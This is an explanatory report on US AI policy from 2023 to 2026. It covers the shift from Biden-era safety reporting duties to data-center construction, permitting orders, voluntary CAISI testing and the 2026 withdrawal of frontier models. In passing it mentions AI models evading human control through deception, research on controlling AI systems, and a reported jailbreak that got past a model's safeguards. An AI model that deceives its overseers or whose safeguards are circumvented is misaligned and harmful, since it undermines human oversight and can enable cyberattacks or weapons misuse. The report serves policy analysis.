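# Infrastructure-first AI policy in the United States and its effect on AI safety regulation

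## What is an infrastructure-first view of AI policy, and what would it mean for it to displace safety rules?

Infrastructure-first AI policy treats artificial intelligence mainly as a construction problem. Large AI models run on thousands of specialized chips in data centers, which need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. On this view, the government's main job is to help companies build enough data centers soon enough. The US federal government has largely taken this view since 2025, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" It can support construction with the same tools used for highways and pipelines, including public land, loans, new power lines and faster permitting (the environmental reviews and official approvals that a project needs before work can start).

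Safety regulation, by contrast, consists of binding rules on the companies that develop AI models, meant to reduce severe harm from the models themselves, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help or an automated cyberattack. A rule might require a developer to test a model before release, disclose the results, protect the model from theft, or wait for official approval. A data center can comply with every building and pollution code and still be used to train a dangerous model, so neither kind of policy can substitute for the other.

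An official can want data centers without holding the infrastructure-first view, which is that AI policy should mainly be about building infrastructure. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, also wants governments to treat AI as infrastructure, but means that they should watch for dependency, concentration and lock-in, which is closer to regulation than to construction.

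Displacement means that the push to build AI infrastructure weakens safety regulation. This causal link is the hard part to establish. "Weakens" is also ambiguous, and it helps to know first how much safety regulation there was.

### The starting point in 2023 and 2024

Federal AI safety regulation was new and limited when building infrastructure became the priority. Its main component was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The 36-page *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered privacy, discrimination, workers and the government's own use of AI, mostly through instructions to agencies. Section 4 dealt with developers. It focused on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks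 that pose a serious security risk. Its examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies to report on such models. Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the finished model's weights (its parameters; anyone who steals them has the model), and their defenses against intruders. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body, had 270 days to write guidelines for those tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and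 computing power.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duties covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. They also covered any cluster in a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

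All of these were duties to report. Section 4.2 set no minimum score for models and gave nobody the power to stop a release. Licensing, which Congress discussed, would have provided that power. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would have an independent body license them. Congress enacted neither proposal. At the end of 2024, no federal statute regulated the safety of advanced AI models, and the reporting duty rested on an executive order.

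### What an order can do, and what takes a statute

An executive order is a written directive from the president. The Constitution does not address such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, so the legal effect of each one depends on the authority behind it (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). The reporting duties in Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defense. An order can be issued quickly because it needs no vote, and it has the force of law while it is in effect.

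The next president can undo an executive order as quickly as it was issued. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of rules on what federal contractors must tell their workers about union rights. President Clinton issued an order in 1993, President George W. Bush revoked it in 2001, and President Obama reversed the policy again in 2009. Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, an annotated section of the federal code.

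A statute stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. It can create new penalties, appropriate money, and preempt state law, which means overriding it on the same subject. An executive order cannot do these things on the president's authority alone. Even an order within the president's powers is not always enough to achieve a policy. The Congressional Research Service cites the example of Obama's order to take steps toward closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility.

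Statutes are slow because of the Senate, where senators can hold up most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate takes a vote called cloture, which needs three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100. *Filibusters and Cloture in the US Senate* (2014) notes that opponents can usually filibuster a bill at least twice, first on the motion to take it up and then on the bill itself. Senator Bingaman's office wrote in a guide for students that cloture almost always requires some support from both parties. Republicans held 53 seats when Congress opened in January 2025, so a party-line bill started seven votes short of cloture. The main exception is budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets tax and spending measures pass with a simple majority.

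The Senate's 60-vote threshold can stop a safety bill, a permitting bill or a federal ban on state AI laws. It also means that bills normally fail, and Congress passed no AI safety statute in 2023 or 2024. The absence of one in 2025 or 2026 is therefore weak evidence that anything displaced safety legislation.

### How a frame and an agenda shape policy

Two bodies of research describe how one way of talking about an issue might crowd out another. The first, on framing, starts from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". A full frame includes a definition of the problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a recommended remedy. His best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a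 disease that would otherwise kill 600. One option was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was worded as "200 people will be saved", but by 22 percent when the same outcome was worded as "400 people will die".

Executive Order 14110 measured computing clusters in operations per second because the concern was what a model trained there might be able to do. It treated dangerous capability as the problem, and testing and disclosure as the remedy. Order 14318, which President Trump signed in July 2025 to speed up data-center permits, uses megawatts instead, defining a "Data Center Project" as a facility that adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI work. It treats federal regulatory burden as the problem; its remedies include lighter environmental review, financial support and federal land, and none of its sections concerns what a model can do.

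Such omissions are central to Entman's account because a frame draws attention away from whatever it leaves out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, he writes, American politicians and the press debated whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first and probably go to war later. They rarely considered negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A debate over AI could narrow in the same way, to whether data centers should be built quickly or should first have to pay for their own power lines. But Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. A slogan in a White House document shows what the White House chose to stress, but it is weak evidence of why a senator voted a certain way.

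The other body of research is about agenda-setting, the process by which some problems get a government's attention before others. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) separates three streams: attention to a problem, a workable solution, and policymakers' willingness and ability to act. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that for Kingdon the streams can arise in any order but must meet during a brief "window of opportunity". Attention often shifts before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so people who already have one are at an advantage. Energy developers had wanted faster permitting for years before AI became a new reason for it, whereas licensing for AI models was still an outline in 2023.

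Limited attention is also the core of the theory that Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed in the 1990s. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) write in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that Congress and the president can handle only one or a few high-profile issues at a time. Small communities of specialists handle the rest in parallel, and policy there changes slowly. An industry does best when a favorable public image protects its community. Jones and Baumgartner (2010) write in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* that the most useful images invoke things nobody in politics can oppose, such as economic growth or independence from foreign domination. Civilian nuclear power had such an image until its opponents shifted attention to danger and environmental damage, and its protected position then began to collapse. Data centers could gain or lose a similar image.

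How people define an issue also affects which congressional committee gets it. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, followed issues through committee hearings and found that particular committees lean in particular directions and that new committees claim an issue once its definition changes. King (1994), who examined hearings of the House Commerce Committee from 1947 to 1990, adds that jurisdiction can have "a tremendous impact" on what policy emerges, if any. In AI policy, a bill on transmission lines goes to members who specialize in energy, while a bill on testing models is more likely to go to the commerce committees and one on liability to the judiciary committees. If "AI policy" comes to mean power supply, energy specialists will have the most say over it.

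### Three meanings of displacement

In the most literal sense, displacement means crowding out, where hearings, floor time and staff go to power and permits and less remains for model risk. Researchers could test for this with the kinds of measures Baumgartner and colleagues used to trace federal crime policy in the late 1960s. They tracked press coverage, the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings, which all rose together before federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. If infrastructure is crowding out AI safety, the number of safety hearings and bills should fall as infrastructure activity rises, ideally in the same committees. A fall in safety's share of hearings and bills is not enough evidence, because that share also drops when infrastructure activity grows and the amount of safety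 work stays the same.

Steady or rising safety activity would count against displacement, and so would a decline that began before the building push. The theory allows for either result. If energy specialists handle data centers while commerce specialists handle model testing, the two can proceed side by side and compete only for the time of party leaders and the president. Building could even draw attention to AI risk, since people who first take an interest because of a proposed data center nearby may go on to ask what its computers are for.

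Repeal or blocking is a more concrete kind of loss, in which someone removes an existing safety rule, or stops one close to adoption, for the sake of building. Showing this requires identifying the rule and the act that removed or stopped it. Stated motives help, though politicians tend to give whichever reason is most persuasive. A legal mechanism is stronger evidence. For example, a law that withholds infrastructure money from states that enforce AI rules explicitly links building to deregulation. Timing can count against the claim. If the repeal came before the building program, or the people responsible had promised it earlier on other grounds, safety rules were still weakened, but not because of the building agenda.

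Substitution is harder to detect because no safety rule has to disappear. It happens when voters and legislators want something done about AI, Congress passes a law on permits or electricity bills, and the pressure for AI rules fades even though the law contains none. Good evidence would be lawmakers citing such a measure as their answer to AI, negotiators trading safety provisions for building provisions, or sponsors dropping a safety bill after an infrastructure bill passes. If the same sponsors keep pressing for safety rules afterwards, with as many votes as before, substitution has not happened. A law that protects ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay electricity bills, may fully address the complaint that prompted it. It becomes a substitute only if people treat it as having also addressed concerns about the AI models themselves.

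One event can fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, a single bill might speed up permits and preempt state AI laws, which would count as blocking because of the bill's terms and as substitution because of the politics behind it. All three claims also depend on what would have happened without the building agenda. Given the votes needed in the Senate, it is plausible that few safety rules would have passed anyway.

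### Why the two agendas need not conflict

Building quickly and regulating models are legally compatible. Order 14110 had already tied a safety duty to physical infrastructure by requiring owners of large computing clusters to report them. President Biden's Order 14141 of January 14, 2025 went further, offering federal sites for AI data centers on terms that included duties about the models. Such a term is a safety condition, meaning a safety or security duty that a developer must accept to receive public land, money, permits or another public benefit. Order 14318, which replaced Order 14141, offers benefits including loans, grants, tax incentives and leases on military bases, but requires no model tests or reports in return. Orders 14141 and 14318 were both meant to speed up data center construction, so their difference on safety came from a choice about which terms to attach.

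Building infrastructure and regulating safety still conflict in some ways. Reviews take staff and time, and a developer racing its competitors will resent both. People who think more computing power is itself dangerous, because it brings more capable models sooner, will object to building data centers under any conditions. For everyone else, much of the conflict depends on when a safety requirement applies. A security review that must finish before a permit is issued can delay construction by months, while a requirement to test a model before release applies after the data center is running and need not delay construction.

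## What did the July 2025 AI Action Plan order, and what did it say about safety?

The White House released the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. President Trump had ordered his advisers that January to produce it within 180 days. They invited suggestions and received more than 10,000, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

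The plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies, not orders, and CSET stresses that they are proposals limited to the tools the federal government has. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* puts the number at more than 90, while Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington think tank, counts 103. Three executive orders that Trump signed the same day did have legal force. They dealt with data-center permits, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the models that the government buys, and none of them concerned severe harm from AI models.

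### Three pillars and a slogan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The infrastructure pillar takes up only about six of the plan's 23 pages and eight of its 30 sections, and some of those eight deal with cybersecurity rather than construction.

The AI Action Plan uses the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" on the first page of its introduction, at the end of a short paragraph on data centers and the energy to run them. That paragraph describes the obstacles as "radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape", meaning climate policy and slow permitting. The previous paragraph, on innovation, makes the case against regulating AI. In it, the signatories quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in Paris in February 2025 that onerous rules would favor established companies and paralyze a promising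 technology.

The slogan was aimed at environmental law, so it is poor evidence that the White House wanted data centers instead of safety rules. But the two arguments both assume that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and that anything slowing American companies helps their rivals.

The innovation pillar also recommends that agencies find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, review Federal Trade Commission cases from the Biden years, and steer funds away from states with burdensome AI laws. A section on open models, which anyone can download and modify, describes the choice of whether and how to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer". That position rules out a government body that approves models before release.

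### The building program

The infrastructure pillar begins with electricity. American energy capacity has barely grown since the 1970s, while China has expanded its grid quickly, according to AGORA's archived full text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The first set of recommendations is mainly about permits, starting with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve or fund a major project.

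A "categorical exclusion" is an agency's finding that a type of project normally has no significant effect on the environment, which lets such projects skip the long study. Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026) reports that an exclusion can shorten permitting from several years to a few weeks in the most extreme cases. The plan recommends creating new exclusions for data centers and letting agencies use each other's. It also recommends wider use of FAST-41, a process from a 2015 law that puts the federal reviews of a large project on a public timetable. Finally, it proposes a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act that would let data-center developers start work without first notifying the government.

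Under the plan, agencies with large landholdings should look for sites for data centers and the power plants that serve them. All this construction must use computing, energy and telecommunications equipment that is free of technology from foreign adversaries.

The plan's first step for the grid is to keep existing power plants from closing early and to use backup generators when demand peaks. The second is to upgrade existing lines to carry more power and find ways for large users to cut their consumption at critical times. New connections should go first to "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on when needed. The plan gives geothermal, fission and fusion as examples of new sources, and CSET notes that it omits solar and wind.

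The plan recommends that the Commerce Department keep funding American chip factories but drop "all extraneous policy requirements". CSET reads this as a reference to the Biden administration's practice of asking subsidized companies for other commitments, such as childcare for workers. A safety condition on data-center support would work in much the same way, so the White House might object to it on the same grounds. But the ban on adversary equipment is also a condition, so the White House objected only to particular conditions.

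The workforce section covers training for electricians, heating and cooling technicians and other trades, mostly through apprenticeships and courses designed with employers. A separate section recommends technical standards for high-security military and intelligence data centers that can withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. For the commercial data centers where companies train their most capable models, the plan offers only cooperation between developers and security agencies.

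### Executive Order 14318

The order on permits turned much of the infrastructure pillar into instructions. Its benefits go to "Qualifying Projects", and there are four ways to qualify:

- the sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the secretary of commerce;
- the project adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand;
- the project protects national security;
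- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The order counts a facility as a data-center project only if it needs more than 100 megawatts for AI work, roughly the average consumption of 80,000 American homes. Every such project therefore qualifies automatically by the second route. The other routes matter more for the second group of eligible projects, which supply what data centers depend on. The Federal Register text lists transmission lines, gas pipelines, coal and nuclear power equipment, chips, network switches and data storage, and the factories that make them.

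The Commerce Department must start an initiative to support these projects financially. The support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which a buyer agrees in advance to buy what a project will produce. The order provides no new money but directs agencies to find existing programs that could help.

Besides providing for exclusions, the order makes federal funding less likely to trigger an environmental review. NEPA requires a review only for a "major Federal action", and federal financial aid does not count as one if the agency has little control over how the recipient uses it. Under the order, agencies presume that they lack such control whenever federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost. If a company built a $2 billion data center with a $900 million federal loan, the loan alone would presumably not trigger a review, though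 a lease of federal land for the same project might.

Other sections speed up the reviews that remain. Wildlife agencies are to consider ten years of common construction work in one consultation instead of reviewing each project separately. The Environmental Protection Agency must identify polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse, and ease rules under the clean air, clean water and toxic substances laws. The Departments of the Interior and Energy are to authorize building on suitable federal sites, and the Defense Department may lease land on military bases through competitive bidding.

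### What the plan contains on risk

In its introduction, the plan commits to preventing AI from being misused or stolen and to monitoring for "emerging and unforeseen risks". Several sections follow up on this commitment. One says that the inner workings of the most advanced models are poorly understood, which makes it hard to rely on them where lives are at stake. It recommends research on interpretability (explaining why a model produced a given output), control (keeping a system within set limits) and robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make it fail).

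Under another section, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would lead evaluations of whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Part of the rationale is that American models are ahead, so the dangers they pose today preview what rival countries' models will be able to do later.

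| Recommendation | Who would carry it out | Does it bind AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | No; it funds research |
| Better methods for evaluating AI | The standards institute NIST and other science agencies | No; the guidelines are for federal agencies |
| Security tests of frontier models | CAISI, with weapons and cyber experts from other agencies | No; developers take part as partners |
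| Protection of AI companies against spies and thieves | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies | No; it relies on collaboration |
| Sharing of cyber threats and plans for AI incidents | Homeland Security, NIST and others | No; companies receive guidance |
| Tighter enforcement of chip export controls | Commerce and intelligence agencies | No safety duty for model developers; the controls apply to chip exports |
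| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Federal research funders and the White House science office | No; it binds institutions that receive federal research money |

DNA screening is the strictest of these measures. Companies that make genetic material to order could unknowingly supply someone building a pathogen, and AI might help that person design it. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it recommends enforcing this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The White House was willing to put an enforceable condition on public money to reduce a catastrophic risk, but it proposed nothing similar for the companies that train AI models.

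The plan's closest thing to a duty on AI developers is a condition on federal purchasing. Under the plan, agencies should buy language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". A company can avoid this condition by not selling to the government.

*AI Safety Newsletter #60*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, praised the plan's "surprisingly strong focus on AI safety" and listed eight relevant sections. The praise is fair relative to the administration's earlier rhetoric. But the plan is much weaker than Biden's Order 14110, which required developers to report their training runs and test results, because the plan would restore none of those duties. The plan treats safety as a subject for research and testing, not for binding rules. The closest it comes to regulation is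 a remark that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

### The case for building first

The plan's main argument is competition with China. The signatories write that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages, and that China has been adding power plants and transmission lines much faster than the United States. A year later, *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* (Dorsey and Wagoner, 2026) made the same case against slowing down, arguing that data centers let the country keep its lead in an AI arms race. Industry welcomed the plan. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the chip designer Arm, which expected faster data-center construction, and the Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief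 executives, which supported the permitting changes.

The Center for AI Safety disputes the idea that America must dominate AI or give up its benefits. It argues that AI's benefits could spread as those of electricity and the internet did, far beyond the countries that led their development. It thinks the real motive for the race is the balance of power with China. It accepts that Chinese dominance of AI development is a reasonable worry, but thinks racing creates its own dangers, which the government should manage rather than simply speeding up the race. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) notes that some experts consider the race futile.

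The comparison with electricity is a stronger objection to the plan's economic argument than to its military one, since a lead of even a year or two could matter in a conflict. But the need to build quickly does not by itself rule out safety testing, which can wait until a data center is running. The race is a reason to oppose safety rules only if the rules would delay American companies more than the risks justify, and the plan contains no estimate of this.

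The plan does not mention another argument for building data centers in the United States, which is that American inspectors and courts can easily reach them there. If the country runs short of power, companies may train their most capable models in countries with electricity to spare. A government that might one day regulate frontier training therefore has a reason to keep it at home. People worried about AI risk may find this argument more persuasive than the one about winning the race. But location only makes rules easier to enforce, and the rules would still have to be written. American companies also remain subject to American law when they use servers abroad. The plan's third pillar weakens the case further, since it favors exporting AI hardware and models to any country "willing to join America’s AI alliance". The Center for AI Safety warns that such exports could put dangerous capabilities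 in malicious hands unless the buyers have strong security.

Physical security is a related reason to build data centers in the United States. American agencies can more easily protect a domestic site from spies and sabotage, and can keep suspect foreign equipment out of it. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memo told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers against foreign adversaries. This argument depends on the sites being secure. Order 14318 does not require developers who receive its loans or land to protect model weights, so a developer could take the support and still leave its models easy to steal.

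Other critics focus on what the plan leaves out. *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, identifies a gap in ensuring that the private systems people and businesses use are safe and secure, and proposes independent assurance, meaning outside checks. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, welcomed the cuts to red tape in its paper *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), but even it listed interpretability among several "high-stakes gaps" where the federal government might need to do more. The plan does have a section on interpretability, so the complaint is fair only if research funding is not enough.

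Local opponents object to the data centers themselves, especially their use of energy and water. *White House to Rally Utilities, Data Centers for AI Power Cost Pledge* (Perrotta, 2026) reported that the White House responded to one of their concerns in July 2026 by inviting utilities and data-center developers to promise not to pass costs on to the public. The promise was voluntary, like the plan's approach to testing models.

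### What agencies had done by late 2026

White House officials expected to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The Wilson Center checked the public record as of August 27, 2026, after thirteen months. It judged seven of the 103 recommendations complete, 54 partly implemented, and nine in progress. It could not verify the other 33, some of which may have led to work that agencies keep secret. "Complete" is a modest standard, met when an agency had produced a public administrative output such as a report or a program.

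Of the plan's construction measures, permitting had moved furthest. An expansion by the data-center company QTS in Richmond became the first data-center project to enter FAST-41, and a campus in Ohio followed. In April 2026 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (2026) issued guidance on creating categorical exclusions under NEPA, reminding agencies that the law does not require them to ask for public comment when they create one. The Energy Department then adopted a Coast Guard exclusion for new construction (Department of Energy, *DOE Adoption of U.S. Coast Guard CX L14 (July 13, 2026)*, 2026).

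Some of these steps did not come from the plan. According to Nuclear News' *DOE announces NEPA exclusion for advanced reactors* (2026), the Energy Department's exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors, which took effect in February 2026, grew out of orders on nuclear power that Trump signed two months before the plan appeared. The department had also listed 16 federal sites as possible locations for data centers in April 2025. The Wilson Center found that by August 2026 the department had chosen four of them for a first round. At its Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, officials had picked a company to negotiate a lease but had not signed one.

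The Energy Department had offered about $1.9 billion for better transmission lines, and federal energy regulators had told all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. The Wilson Center found no completed data centers, added megawatts or measurably faster permits that it could credit to the plan. It blamed the general difficulty of building in America more than the administration. Large projects take years, so thirteen months is too soon to call the building program a failure.

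The safety research advanced, but slowly. In September 2025 a White House memo made interpretability, control and robustness priorities for federal research money, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The following January, officials met eight leading AI companies to choose research problems, and the resulting report by DARPA (2026) cites page 9 of the plan as its mandate. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced the program of that name on June 1, more than ten months after the plan. The program pairs university teams with AI companies' computing power and models to work on 15 research challenges. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page on the program's website, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects. According to GovSignals, the program added a fourth area, assurance, for a second round of challenges, one of which was to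 control AI systems that carry out research on their own.

CAISI was testing models regularly. The Wilson Center names three evaluations, all of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Wilson Center found no public sign of how agencies used the results. For secure data centers, NIST had produced a first draft of an analysis of threats and security gaps.

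Biosecurity had the weakest public record of implementation, even though the plan's strictest safety recommendation concerned it. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide enforcement of DNA screening and no system for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers. Federal funding still depended on a 2024 framework under which suppliers attest that they screen orders, the kind of voluntary assurance the plan had proposed to replace.

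Meanwhile, the White House responded to dangerous models in ways the plan had not described. In June 2026 it used a temporary export control to limit foreign access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on national security now looked prescient, but that the administration's handling of security flaws had departed from the plan and unsettled markets. In September Trump presented a voluntary safety pact with AI companies and also backed more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise working with the companies instead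 of regulating them.

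## What happened to federal oversight of AI risk after January 2025?

The reporting duties in Order 14110 ended on President Trump's first day in office. He revoked the order through Order 14148, which also cancelled many other Biden policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it, so the duties ended with the order.

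Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", Adam Conner writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The decision to repeal the order therefore predates the AI Action Plan by at least eight months.

Three days after revoking Order 14110, Trump signed Order 14179. The new order, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and calls for AI systems free of ideological bias. It required officials to review all agency actions taken under Order 14110 and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. It does not mention data centers or electricity.

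On February 11, 2025, three weeks after the federal reporting duties ended, Vice President Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Few senior officials have set building against safety so directly.

### From safety institute to CAISI

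The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, announcing the change, complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. He made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. It was to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, evaluate foreign models, and oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies. The institute had always been small, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024, and it never had the power to make a company submit a model.

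Its access to models came from agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not require anyone to publish test results and did not cover every frontier developer. The testing continued after the change of president and later expanded. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wrote in May 2026 that many other leading developers had just made their models available too.

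The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks. The shift is not clear-cut, because Executive Order 14110 also addressed weapons and hacking, and the government continued to fund research into controlling AI systems. The clearer change is that developers' participation in federal oversight became voluntary.

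### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with breakthrough hacking abilities, and the White House began work on an order in response. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft had included a request for 90 days of early access to developers' models. In the version he signed on June 2, Trump asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

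The text of Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out a process in several steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model while they are still working on it.
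3. The developer of a covered model gives the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The model then goes to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners can use it to find and repair their own weaknesses before a wider release.

Participation is voluntary for developers. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Separately, the Treasury Department had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate how they search for software flaws and release patches.

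The new order was narrower than Order 14110 because it could cover a model only if the model was good at hacking. A model that made biological weapons much easier to produce but was poor at hacking would not be covered. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, had only a consulting role. But the order committed the government to measuring a dangerous ability directly, whereas Order 14110 had used the amount of computing in a training run as its trigger and relied largely on developers' reports of their own tests.

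Early readings of the order differed. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the government benchmark as a stronger basis for reviewing models than anything in Biden's order, and one that a later mandatory system could use. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the order to "accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. It also questions why the agencies with most of the government's cyber expertise would only advise the Treasury on the clearinghouse. Both assessments are based on the order's text, and the administration soon went well beyond it.

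### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model for general use, on June 9. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, told the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and citizens, and officials normally apply them to products such as advanced chips and military sensors. The restriction ended public access for Americans as well, probably because online services seldom know their users' nationality.

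The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes a disagreement over how serious the flaw was and whether adversaries could exploit it. Amazon apparently reported the jailbreak, according to *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Transformer objected that officials had acted without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous, and only after customers had begun to depend on the model. The classified tests and the framework that Trump had ordered ten days earlier were not due until August 1.

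*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, recounts that the Anthropic models returned on July 1. By then, the government had influenced another company's release. On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited preview, and Sam Altman called it "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Anthropic models had been unavailable for 19 days, and the wide release of GPT-5.6 had been delayed by at least 12.

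Fear of dangerous hacking may not have been the government's only motive. Since February the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it wanted to designate a "supply chain risk". Adam Thierer, a libertarian technology analyst, said in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". Hostility to Anthropic could explain the events of June 12 but not the request to OpenAI two weeks later. Concern about the models' abilities explains both, though hostility could still be why officials used a much harsher method against Anthropic.

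### Why critics call this licensing

Conner argues that the administration in effect created a licensing system for frontier models without calling it one. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it to everyone. In his view, these steps amount to licensing only when taken together, because the export controls on Anthropic work as a threat to any developer who turns down a "voluntary" request.

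People with quite different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cites the same two cases. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a forecast by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

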